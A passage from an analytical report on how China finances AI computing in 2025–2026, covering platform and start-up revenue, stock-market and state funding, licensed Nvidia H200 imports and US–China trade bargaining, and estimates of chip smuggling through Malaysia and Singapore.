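Rhodium's total for seven companies is almost the same, $10.7 billion, although its estimate for DeepSeek is only half as large. That would cover less than 8% of the year's capex. Both totals understate what the platforms earn from AI, because the figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mainly count sales of access to models. Neither total includes Tencent, which attributes part of a 22% rise in its second-quarter advertising revenue to AI.

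The small revenue has more to do with prices than with the number of users. About 6% of the users of MiniMax's apps paid for them in the first nine months of 2025, compared with about 5% for ChatGPT. But MiniMax's video service costs as little as 55 yuan ($8) a month, against $20 for the basic ChatGPT Plus plan. Publishing models for anyone to download lowers prices further. Within three weeks of Zhipu releasing its GLM 5.3 Flash model in August 2026, 26 other companies were selling access to it on the marketplace OpenRouter, eight of them at lower prices. Zhipu's share of the traffic fell from 88% to 22%.

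Faster growth in China would not change much of this. The price competition and free models would remain, and several of the start-ups already earn most of their revenue abroad, including MiniMax (61% in the first half of 2026). A late-2025 Reuters commentary, *China's slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing*, described a loop in which price wars keep margins low, low margins keep share prices low, and companies then have less to invest. The loop would also operate in a boom, though a weak economy makes it harder for companies to raise prices and escape it.

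### Investors and the stock market

AI start-ups have no shopping site and few assets that a bank would accept as security, so they depend on money from investors. Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. By April, Zhipu's shares had risen more than 570% above their issue price and MiniMax's more than 470%, according to *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze* (Gordon, 2026). Zhipu lost 4.7 billion yuan in 2025 on revenue of 724 million yuan.

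Four start-ups (Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot) together raised 9 billion yuan from private investors in 2025. In the first eight months of 2026, they raised 179 billion yuan from private investors and the stock market, more than a quarter of it in DeepSeek's May round.

Much of this money creates demand for chips. Epoch AI calculated from the companies' listing documents that $180 million of MiniMax's $314 million of expenses in the first three quarters of 2025 went on computing, as did $192 million of Zhipu's $312 million in the first half. That is about 60% for both. If all four companies spent at that rate, the 179 billion yuan would pay for about 107 billion yuan of computing, equal to a ninth of China's AI capex in 2026. The companies rent much of this computing from the platforms, so the money is income for the platforms' data centres and shouldn't be added to the platforms'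 capex.

By late November, shares of Zhipu and MiniMax had fallen to roughly a tenth of their highs, according to City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars*. The STAR 50, an index of large companies on Shanghai's technology board, had fallen 43% since late July, according to *China’s AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026).

A large fall in an AI company's market value makes it much more expensive to raise money. Zhipu had annualised revenue of about $1.6 billion in August, and Rhodium estimated its market value at 46 times that, or about $74 billion. In September, Zhipu set out to raise $5 billion, about 7% of its value, through shares and convertible bonds (bonds that investors can exchange for shares). If the company's value fell to a fifth of the August figure, $5 billion would equal about a third of it. Existing owners would probably choose to raise less and rent fewer chips.

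China's economic growth doesn't explain the STAR 50's crash, because official growth rose slightly in the third quarter while the index was collapsing. Exame reported in July that chip shares were falling on fears of excess supply and doubts about whether the AI boom would last, which also worried investors in other countries. Start-up budgets depend heavily on how investors feel about AI and only loosely on Chinese GDP.

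Chipmakers have also raised money on the stock market. Biren, which designs AI processors, listed in Hong Kong in early 2026, and CXMT, a memory maker, had a very successful debut later in the year. This money can increase the supply of Chinese chips a few years later, though it doesn't raise buyers' budgets. A long slump in share prices would hurt both.

Foreign investors could make the start-ups less dependent on Chinese markets, but their share of Chinese venture deals fell from 54.8% in 2018 to about 20% in 2023, according to ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. US rules that restrict American investment in Chinese AI and chip companies took effect only in January 2025, so most of the decline has other causes, including China's crackdown on its technology companies from late 2020. China also restricts foreign investment. DeepSeek's funding round was closed to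 foreign investors, according to a Caixin article that Global Neighbours republished. Lending is more open, and global banks took part in ByteDance's loan.

### State money

The central government invests in chipmakers mainly through the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, often called the Big Fund. The fund raised 139 billion yuan in its first phase in 2014, 204 billion in its second in 2019, and 344 billion in its third in May 2024. The total of 687 billion yuan is consistent with the nearly $100 billion since 2014 reported in a news article republished by The Lowdown Blog (2025). Six large state banks contributed 114 billion yuan to the third phase, about a third of it, so the fund depends on both the banking system and the budget.

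If the third phase lasts about five years, as the first two did, it will invest around 69 billion yuan a year, about 7% of what companies are spending on AI infrastructure in 2026. The fund matters more for chip production, because it pays for factories and equipment that private investors consider too risky.

The fund may have begun to finance an AI developer as well. Fortune (2026) reported in May that it was the lead investor in DeepSeek's first funding round, while Caixin Global (2026) wrote a few days later that it had been invited to take part. Rhodium still expected in September that state money would stay concentrated on chips and largely avoid the developers of the leading models. Its investment figures support that view. Since 2023, government funds and investment platforms have supplied 47% of the equity going into AI chips and servers, and banks, most of them state-owned, have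 supplied another 14%. The government's direct share is about 30% in AI cloud companies, and private investors provide most of the money for models.

Local governments have lost much more money from land sales than the Big Fund provides. Their net financing from land sales fell by 1.7% of GDP between 2020 and 2025. At the current size of the economy, that is about 2.4 trillion yuan a year, or seven times the fund's third phase. Over a decade, central and local government venture funds invested $912 billion in strategic industries such as AI, using land sale proceeds, tax revenue and contributions from state-owned partners, according to SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a research brief from Stanford University.

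Cities short of cash can still help data centres in other ways. Moody's lists land, access to green energy, infrastructure subsidies, faster approvals and tax incentives among the support that regional governments give them. Some of these cost little up front and leave a company with more of its own money for chips.

Bank credit is plentiful and cheap. The median interest rate on Tencent's long-term yuan loans was 2.8% in 2025. At that rate, borrowing 100 billion yuan costs 2.8 billion yuan a year in interest, less than a twentieth of Tencent's net profit in the third quarter of 2026. Banks also like to lend against data centres, which they can seize if the borrower fails, and they ask for less public disclosure than bond investors.

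Smaller operators often use leasing companies, which buy the chips and collect rent. More than half of the new computing centre projects in the first half of 2026 involved this kind of finance. It carries a risk that property lending doesn't, because nobody knows what an AI chip will be worth in three years. A Sichuan company that had financed its chips through leasing went bankrupt, and 15 licensed lessors took losses in the second quarter, according to 虎嗅网.

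The state plans to do more in the next five years. The Communist Party's proposals for the 2026 to 2030 plan, published in October 2025, call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in integrated circuits and several other technologies. The Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* mentions a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan and a reported plan to spend 2 trillion yuan on data centres over five years. The data centre plan would average 400 billion yuan a year, more than two fifths of this year's AI capex. But such plans often include money that state telecoms companies and others would have spent anyway, so the amount of new spending is probably much smaller.

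### Does weak growth starve chip budgets or feed them?

Researchers at Rhodium have made the case that a weak economy starves technology spending since at least 2024, when Boullenois, Tian and Gormley (2024), in *The Mountain is High, the Lead Investor is Far Away*, argued that the slowdown was heavily constraining the money behind Beijing's industrial policy. Applied to AI chips, the argument has four premises:

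1. Weak growth cuts the revenue and profits of the companies that buy chips.
2. It cuts taxes and land sales, so the state has less to invest.
3. It makes investors less willing to fund AI companies.
4. Companies cannot make up the difference by borrowing or by spending less on other things.

The opposite argument is that weak growth feeds chip budgets. One version comes from a Chinese author, Cheng, whose essay China Banking News' *Why China believes it will win the global AI race* summarises. Cheng regards the state's control of finance, which lets it channel credit to priority sectors, as one of China's most important tools in the AI competition. Cytera (2026), in *The AI Financial Fault Line*, also suggests that China's way of financing AI may survive a downturn better than America's. The premises are roughly these:

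1. When property and construction shrink, savings and bank credit lose their main outlet and money becomes cheap.
2. Chinese leaders respond to weak growth by giving technology a higher priority.
3. Banks, funds and local officials then move money into technology, instead of keeping old borrowers alive.
4. Enough of the money reaches the companies that buy or make AI chips.

The argument that a weak economy leaves less money for chips applies only weakly to the big platforms, since a 5% fall in consumer revenue is estimated to cut their spending by at most 10%. The argument that the property slump drains government funding holds for local governments but not for the central government, which set up the largest phase of the Big Fund in the slump's third year. Even the local evidence is mixed. Local governments have started fewer new venture funds since 2019, two years before the slump began,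 so falling land sales can't be the original cause.

The third premise fitted the years after 2021 well. Private venture capital collapsed, and government-led funds rose from 30% of the money committed to Chinese funds in 2020 to 41% in 2023, or 78% with state-owned companies included, according to Rhodium Group. The premise no longer held in 2026. AI start-ups raised more than 110 billion yuan in the first quarter, 185% more than a year earlier, according to figures from the research firm Zero2IPO reported by OODA Loop. Total private equity and venture investment grew by only about 15%, to 234 billion yuan, so investment outside AI must have fallen by about a quarter, from roughly 165 billion to 124 billion.

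Total investment in China fell in January to July 2026 while investment in AI kept rising (BOFIT 2026). This shift fits the feeding argument, but excitement about AI would have produced it in a strong economy too, and these trends don't show that the money came out of property. Rhodium described banks rolling over loans to weak companies in 2024 because writing them off would have reduced the banks' profits. Credit tied up in this way can't move to anything new.

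The first premise of the feeding argument has the best support. Credit is cheap, willing borrowers are scarce, and companies such as Tencent can borrow almost as much as they want. Cheap loans help established companies with assets, but the start-ups that most need money can seldom get them.

China's push to make its own chips doesn't depend on weak growth. Beijing launched its Big Fund for chips in 2014, when the economy was growing by more than 7% a year. The Business Times' *Why China isn't doing more to boost domestic demand* describes a government convinced that dependence on foreign technology is a strategic weakness, and US export controls are reason enough for that belief. If growth recovered, the government would probably still want its own chips and would have more tax revenue to pay for them.

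On the fourth premise, the AI industry's small size favours the feeding argument. Even in 2027, AI will make up only 1.5% to 2% of all investment in China. Moving one more percentage point of national investment into AI would raise AI investment by half or more, so the state could protect AI budgets in a recession with only a small cut to other investment. But state money goes mainly to chipmakers and data centres, so a start-up such as MiniMax would get little of it directly, although it might find more computing power to rent.

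The two arguments therefore mostly apply to different recipients of funding. In a slump, state-backed chipmakers would probably keep their funding, and the big platforms would lose a small part of their budgets and borrow to cover some of the loss. Start-ups would lose the most if the slump also brought down the stock market, though the market can also fall without a slump, as it did in 2026.

Logan Wright, a partner at Rhodium, thinks that money will "probably" be more decisive than chips in the long run, as Stan reports. The cash flows of 2026 make this more plausible than it was a year earlier. But Wright's own study attributes low capital spending in 2025 to the chip shortage, and Moody's still calls access to advanced hardware China's biggest constraint. Wright's forecast depends on a large increase in the supply of chips to China and on investors remaining unwilling to pay for them,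 neither of which has happened yet.

### What state support achieves

The feeding argument also depends on the state spending its money reasonably well, and research on Chinese industrial policy gives mixed results. *Industrial Policy in China*, an IMF working paper by Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao (2025), estimates that cash subsidies, tax breaks, cheap loans and cheap land for favoured sectors total about 4% of GDP a year. That share would be about 5.6 trillion yuan today, six times what Chinese companies are spending on AI infrastructure. The paper also estimates that this support lowers productivity across the economy by about 1.2%, because favoured companies hold on to workers and capital that others would use better.

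In *Picking Winners?*, Branstetter, Li and Ren (2022) compared the subsidies that listed Chinese firms reported between 2007 and 2018 with the firms' productivity. Subsidies tended to go to less productive firms, which did not become more productive afterwards, even when the money was meant for research or new equipment. Employment did rise, which may have been what local officials wanted.

SCCEI reports a better result for AI companies. Government venture funds tended to back firms with less existing software production than private funds did, and these firms grew faster after the investment. This doesn't prove the money caused the growth, because small firms can easily grow quickly in percentage terms and officials may have chosen firms that were already about to expand.

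Productivity is also an incomplete measure of whether investment in chips succeeds. Beijing wants a supply that the United States can't cut off, and it may accept chips that cost more than imported ones to get it. Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-backed chip conglomerate, went bankrupt in 2021 and needed a $9.5 billion rescue, according to The Information. Its investors lost heavily, but Yangtze Memory, which Unigroup had helped found, kept running and is now China's largest maker of flash memory.

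For AI developers, wasted chips may be a more serious problem than wasted subsidies. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), a study of Chinese AI policy by an American research organisation, judged that state support would speed up China's progress, but that officials allocated AI chips to companies inefficiently. China can borrow cheaply to replace wasted subsidies, but advanced chips sent to the wrong data centres are harder to replace because export controls limit how many more it can get.

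## Licensed imports and trade bargaining

To import an H200 legally, a Chinese company needs a licence from the US government and a permit from the Chinese government. Either government can reduce the legal supply to zero, however much the company can pay. China's economy could still affect legal imports if it changed what the two governments allow.

### How a licensed chip reaches China

Nvidia sold the H20 in China until April 2025, when the Trump administration began requiring a licence, which blocked sales at an estimated cost to Nvidia of $5.5 billion. In July officials promised to grant the licences after all (Hawkins, 2025, *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China*). In August they asked for 15% of the revenue in return, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA, AMD to Hand Over 15% of China AI Revenue* (2025). Geoff Gertz of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think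 tank, saw no logic in this, arguing that the United States shouldn't sell the H20 if it endangered national security and had no reason to charge extra if it didn't. By December Beijing was refusing to let H20s in.

That month President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. Under the rules of January 2026, a sale goes through these steps:

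1. The Chinese buyer sets up export compliance procedures, including screening of its own customers, and shows that it won't use the chips for military purposes.
2. Nvidia certifies that American customers have enough supply. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity shipped to US customers for domestic use.
3. BIS reviews the application case by case. Before January it presumed that it would refuse.
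4. Nvidia brings the chips from TSMC's factories in Taiwan to the United States, where an independent laboratory tests them and the government collects a 25% tariff.
5. The NDRC decides whether the chips may enter mainland China.

The 25% charge is possible because the chips pass through the United States on their way to China. The easier review covers only exports from the United States, and BIS still presumes that it will refuse shipments to China from anywhere else, as the law firm Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) explains. The tariff applies to imported chips that are not meant for American use, according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026). The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the charge is an import tariff. The tariff on a chip declared at $20,000 is $5,000.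 While buyers are short of chips rather than money, a charge of that size mostly affects who keeps the money, with little effect on how many chips they buy.

China's side of the process has been slower. In January officials told some technology companies that they would approve H200s only in special circumstances, such as university research, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). No H200s had arrived by April. In July officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited quantities to train models, but should use Chinese chips first to run them.

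Goel's *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments* reported that the first small batches of H200s, about 10,000 chips each for ByteDance and Tencent, entered the mainland in August. Regulators also let companies use H200s in Hong Kong, which is outside the mainland's customs border. Hong Kong has little spare data centre space or power, which limits the value of this permission.

### How many chips got through

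In November the US House Foreign Affairs Committee published BIS's licensing data, which the government normally keeps confidential. The data, press reports and Nvidia's accounts together show where chip shipments stopped.

| Stage | Chips | When |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD chips requested from BIS | 3.4 million | December 2025 – May 2026 |
| Nvidia and AMD chips licensed by BIS | 879,868 | December 2025 – May 2026 |
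| H200s waiting in Hong Kong | about 600,000 | early November 2026 |
| Total H200 approvals planned by Beijing | possibly under 200,000 | reported in July 2026 |
| Licensed chips that Nvidia sold to China | roughly 90,000–120,000 | quarter to 25 October 2026 |
| H200s admitted for each of several large internet companies | about 10,000 | by early November 2026 |

The sales estimate comes from dividing Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter by each of the reported H200 prices, $27,000 and $20,000. The number of H200s may be lower, because the $2.4 billion covers all licensed chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H200 (Financial Express, 2026).

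BIS licensed about a quarter of what the companies requested. The committee's data include approvals for 75,000 H200s each for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*), fewer than the 100,000 per buyer in earlier press reports. ByteDance and Tencent also had approval for about 75,000 comparable AMD chips each. Even at the H200 price for both lots, ByteDance's approved chips would have used only about a third of its 2026 chip budget.

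Every order that Mathur names is marked "not shipped" in the data, which is hard to reconcile with $2.4 billion of sales. The committee's records may be out of date. The Hong Kong stock also seems too large for those sales, since 600,000 chips at $27,000 each would be worth $16 billion, nearly seven times the $2.4 billion that Nvidia sold in the quarter. Most of the chips probably still belong to Nvidia or its distributors, which would be consistent with the 500,000 unsold H200s that Nvidia reportedly held in August.

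If BIS had licensed all 3.4 million chips requested, they would have cost about $92 billion at the H200 price, far more than the three largest buyers could pay. BIS licensed about as many as those buyers could afford, but for most of 2026 Beijing let in so few that the buyers' budgets did not limit imports.

Mainland prices are consistent with this. By the end of October, sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. That is about $112,000 per chip, four times the licensed price, though it also covers the rest of the server and the seller's risk.

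Since November Nvidia has also restricted its own chip sales to China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, the most vocal American advocate of selling to China, resigned on 12 November over an affair with a woman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. China denies that she spied for it. On 17 November the interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper chips to China, without explaining why or for how long. Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, and on 1 December he again urged members of Congress to allow sales to China within limits.

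Buyers' budgets may matter more for weaker chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the US export rules, at a combined list price of more than $35 billion. That is about a quarter of what Rhodium Group expects China to spend on AI infrastructure this year. If the card scores below 2,400 on BIS's performance measure, as the H20 does, 3 million of them amount to at most 450,000 H100e. Such a card would have no quota, so buyers with 10% less to spend would get up to 45,000 fewer H100e. These are only orders, though, and Beijing could block the cards as it blocked the H20.

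### The American dispute over selling

The American case for selling Nvidia chips to China is that each sale replaces one by Huawei. Trump said that H200 sales would cut demand for Chinese chips, according to Virginia Business' *US lawmakers want disclosure of license reviews for Nvidia H200 chip sales*. Huang argues that a ban shields Chinese chipmakers from competition, lets them improve at home and makes them stronger abroad. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in 2025 that the H20 was only Nvidia's "fourth best" chip, so China would come to rely on American technology without getting the best of it. Louis-Vincent Gave, who runs the financial firm Gavekal, compared this strategy to a drug dealer's, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

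Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, rejects the comparison. He wrote in January that China will build its own chip industry whatever the United States does, so selling it chips only gives it "a big boost" in the years before that industry matures. Feith (2026) adds in *AI and the American Dream*, a statement to a Senate committee, that China came to dominate high-speed rail, solar panels and batteries without comparable American controls to push it. Huang and Amodei both have money at stake, since Nvidia would earn from the sales and Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that would use the chips.

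The critics' most detailed estimate comes from McGuire (2025), *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. Even on generous assumptions about its factories, Huawei would produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If Nvidia sold China 3 million H200s in 2026, China would gain more computing power that year than it could make itself in any year until 2028 or 2029.

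Chinese companies probably could not have paid for the 3 million chips in McGuire's scenario, which would have cost $81 billion. If all the companies in Rhodium's $139 billion estimate spent the same share on chips as ByteDance planned to, they would have about $74 billion for chips of every kind. The scenario is better read as an upper bound, and it is the only case involving licensed imports in which China's economy would clearly determine the number of chips.

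Nvidia's sales to China can hold Huawei back only if they take customers from it. Huawei can't fill the orders it already has (DeepSeek got 8% of the chips it asked for), so an H200 sold in 2026 mostly adds to China's total supply of AI chips. The argument for selling is stronger in the long run, because engineers who write code for Nvidia's tools have a reason to stay with Nvidia once Chinese chips are plentiful. But Beijing can prevent that dependence by refusing the chips, and it refused them for most of 2026. The refusal suggests that Chinese officials share Huang's view of what imports would do to domestic chipmakers, and his strategy can't work without their consent.

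The conditions on the sales have not reassured the critics either. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026) reports that Nvidia showed the draft conditions to Alibaba and ByteDance and passed their edits to the US government. A Chinese university with close military ties reportedly bought H200s in October despite being on a US export blacklist. In January the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for a bill that would let Congress block sales of AI chips to adversaries, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026).

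### Does trade strength win looser rules?

If China can make the United States loosen its controls, a stronger Chinese economy might bring in more chips even while supply is limited for all buyers. The argument is that the United States will concede on chips because it would lose more if China withheld goods that American industry needs, access to its large market, or purchases of soybeans and aircraft.

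The goods China restricts in this bargaining are mainly metals. Rare earths are a group of 17 elements used in magnets for electric vehicles, wind turbines and missiles, and China refines more than 90% of the world's supply. Since April 2025 exporters have needed a licence for seven of these elements. In October 2025 China announced much broader controls, then suspended them for a year under a truce with Washington. On 9 November 2026 it extended that suspension to 10 January 2027, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Separately, in December 2024 China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for American chip controls, but it has since suspended that ban.

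| Date | US decision | China's position | Other pressure on Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Blocks the H20 | Starts licensing seven rare earths | Concern that the H20 helps China run AI models |
| July 2025 | Allows the H20 again | Lets more rare earths out after talks | Lobbying by Huang |
| 2025 | Shelves a rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies | Threatens retaliation | – |
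| December 2025 | Allows the H200 | Has suspended its broad rare-earth controls | Lobbying by Huang, worry about Huawei |
| November 2026 | Tightens rules on chips outside China | Can let its suspensions lapse within weeks | The Huang affair, anger in Congress |

China's leverage over rare earths probably helped end the restrictions on the H20. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called them "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London", where the two sides had met in May and June. Lutnick also linked the H20 to rare earths. During the talks, however, American officials had insisted that the H20 was not up for discussion, and Huang's meeting with Trump the week before the reversal may also have influenced the decision. The deal only undid a three-month-old restriction, so China was no better off than in March.

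The shelved rule is a clearer example of trade bargaining affecting export controls, because nobody has suggested that a chipmaker's lobbying explains the decision to drop it. The rule would have extended the US blacklist to any foreign company at least 50% owned by a blacklisted one. According to Feith, the administration dropped it after Beijing threatened to retaliate.

It is hardest to tell whether trade bargaining led to the H200 sales. Trump presented them as an agreement with Xi Jinping, reached weeks after the truce. They also went well beyond restoring an old rule, since no chip as powerful had been legal to export to China before. But if China had bargained hard for the H200, it would be expected to buy it, and within five weeks David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, was complaining that China was "rejecting" it. The administration itself justified the sales by citing Huawei and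 the American chip industry. Nvidia also asked for permission to sell its more advanced Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies wanted more, but never got it.

China's trade leverage did not prevent the United States from tightening chip controls in November 2026. On 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia to meet Xi, BIS issued a rule, effective immediately, against Chinese use of American chips in third countries. China's suspended ban on selling gallium and germanium to the United States was due to resume eleven days later. According to A News, the rule came from the Treasury and the National Security Council, which were pressing for stricter controls than Lutnick's Commerce Department. Beijing said the rule violated understandings between the two presidents. But on 24 November it extended the suspension of the ban to 27 January, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on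 US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

China's leverage may show more in the measures Washington has delayed. Trump suggested that Lutnick had delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*. The United States is also on course to add fewer names to its export blacklist in 2026 than in any year of the past decade. Beijing is waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the November rule, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). Outsiders can't easily tell whether Chinese pressure or ordinary slowness caused a delay, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

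Most of China's leverage has little to do with how fast its economy grows. China makes 99% of the world's primary gallium and would continue to in a recession. Its market matters less to Nvidia than it used to. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, has put China's AI market at $50 billion, about 11% of the company's current annualized sales. In 2022, China supplied 26% of Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia's sales elsewhere have grown so fast that a few percentage points of Chinese growth would barely change China's share, while a collapse of the American AI boom would raise it a lot.

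China's promises to buy American goods depend more on Chinese demand. China will probably buy as many soybeans in 2026 as it pledged, but its purchases of other farm goods have fallen far short, according to HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* (2026). These shortfalls have not visibly reduced China's access to chips.

A weak economy could still make Beijing less willing to use its leverage, because new tariffs on its exports would hurt more than usual while demand at home is weak. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says Beijing needs to stop the "spiral of additional export controls" and should hold off on reimposing its rare-earth controls, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. However, Xi also wants calm relations before a Communist Party congress in 2027, and he would want that even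 in a boom.

### Why Beijing holds back the H200

Chinese officials have said little in public about their reasons. The NDRC and the industry ministry did not answer Reuters' questions about the chips in Hong Kong, so the available explanations come from unnamed officials and executives, and from American analysts. The usual one is that Beijing doesn't want to depend on a supplier that Washington can cut off. That fear is reasonable, since the H20 was legal in March 2025, blocked in April and legal again in July. Beijing also wants Chinese chipmakers to keep getting orders, and early in 2026 officials considered making companies buy a set share of domestic chips alongside Nvidia's.

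McGuire thought that refusing the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. The offer of the H200 soon afterwards fits this reading. But Beijing then held back the H200 for most of a year without getting Blackwell, so by now the tactic has left China with much less computing power than it could have had. Feith mentions another possibility, that Chinese companies could already get better chips by smuggling or renting them, which would have made approving H200s seem less urgent.

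The reported reasons don't include a lack of money, and the whole Hong Kong stock would cost less than 2% of China's trade surplus for the first ten months of 2026.

No study has tested whether a weak economy makes Beijing more willing to import chips. The timing gives the idea a little support. Beijing admitted no H200s in the first quarter, when official growth was 5.0%, and began to let them in after growth slowed to 4.3% in the second. But the reported motive for easing was to help Chinese developers train models that could compete with American ones such as Anthropic's Mythos 5. Beijing also kept large shipments out when retail sales stalled in October.

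A slump could make Beijing more protective if the platforms cut their spending so far that Huawei had unsold chips. Huawei now sells every chip it can make, so an imported H200 takes almost no sales from it. If Huawei had unsold chips, each import would take a sale from a domestic chipmaker, and the state has invested too much in that industry to let its customers leave. But even if platform spending fell 10%, the most that a 5% fall in consumer revenue would cause, Huawei would keep most of its backlog of orders.

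The November rule may affect Beijing's decision more than growth does. If it makes chips harder to rent abroad, Chinese developers will press harder for the H200s in Hong Kong. The NDRC can still release the chips that Chinese companies have already paid for, since those need only Beijing's approval, but any that still belong to Nvidia may fall under the company's halt.

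## Smuggled chips and rented computing power abroad

No quota like the one on licensed imports limits smuggling or rentals from foreign data centres, and higher prices can draw more suppliers into both. Extra money was therefore most likely to bring China more compute through these two routes, at least until the United States restricted rentals in November 2026.

### How many chips smugglers have brought in

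Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The estimate covers finished chips and servers, not rented compute or any high-bandwidth memory smuggled to Chinese chipmakers.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways and averaged the results. For the first estimate, it added up the cases from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100e. It discounted these for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then scaled the total up for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption is that investigators and journalists find about a quarter of the trade, a rate based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. The median was 530,000. For the second estimate, it multiplied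 the number of dealers in China (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (usually between 204 and 12,000) and added an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers. The median was 700,000.

Two cases account for almost 90% of the 282,000. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers, though they explicitly say only that $510 million worth reached China. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company with about 50,000 chips unaccounted for. No court has established either total.

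ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a lower estimate, mainly because it assumes that fewer of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer Blackwell models, such as the B200, which counts as more than two H100e.

| H100e smuggled (median) | 2024 | 2025 | Total through 2025 | 90% range for the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 | 193,500–1.3 million |
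| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

Both totals rely on an earlier model of the 2024 trade from the Center for a New American Security, so their similarity is weaker confirmation than it looks. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Supermicro case became public, so a single discovery can move these figures by 30%.

The top of Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips in 2025 looks too high in a rough check against Chinese budgets. The Financial Times found that more than $1 billion of smuggled chips changed hands between April and July 2025, while the United States was blocking the H20. Epoch AI converts this to about 24,000 chips, or $42,000 each. At that price, its upper estimate of 751,000 chips for the whole year would have cost $31 billion. Chinese companies spent roughly $65 billion on AI infrastructure that year, including about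 $35 billion on chips if they all divided their budgets as ByteDance planned to. Smuggled chips would have taken up nearly all of that $35 billion, leaving little for Huawei, which was selling all the chips it could make. The median estimate of 280,000 chips would have cost about $12 billion, a third of chip spending. That is high but possible, particularly since the $65 billion leaves out some buyers, such as universities.

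Trade statistics provide evidence of smuggling that doesn't depend on indictments or dealers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the Supermicro case's ratio of dollars to computing power, the $3.2 billion difference corresponds to about 180,000 H100e, or about 90,000 if the importers declared the resale price, which can be double the original. Two countries' records of the same trade often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through free-trade zones, and some of the servers may have had no AI chips. But false declarations on the Malaysian side would also produce this pattern, and Malaysian customs officers have found such declarations.

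### Megaspeed and the limits of enforcement

Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, worth $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia could locate only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that traces illicit trade, found that Megaspeed has a complex set of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that Megaspeed also rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia.

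The suspicion is still unproven, and missing chips may have gone somewhere other than China, but a discovery in November strengthened it. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server assembler, traced the serial numbers of a rack of 72 Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre to a Malaysian buyer, who had legally received the rack as a sample in late 2025. Financing documents linked the rack to a facility associated with Alice Huang, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Gigabyte says it had every export permit and a signed promise from the buyer not to resell to restricted destinations. By peak arithmetic speed, the rack equals about 245 H100s.

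Seizures have been small by comparison. In October 2026, Malaysian customs officers seized 30 AI servers worth $12.2 million, declared as electric components, at Kuala Lumpur's airport, according to the Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). They had seized 72 servers there in June. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* puts the total from the suspected network at more than $25 million in at least five cases, which is less than 1% of the gap in the trade statistics for the previous two years.

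Malaysia has required permits for exporting and transshipping American AI chips since 2025, but its government admits that it lacks specific laws against re-exporting them, according to The Rakyat Post. American action against suppliers probably matters more than seizures at airports, because one case against a server maker or a large cloud company can close a channel that carried tens of thousands of chips.

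### What smuggled chips cost

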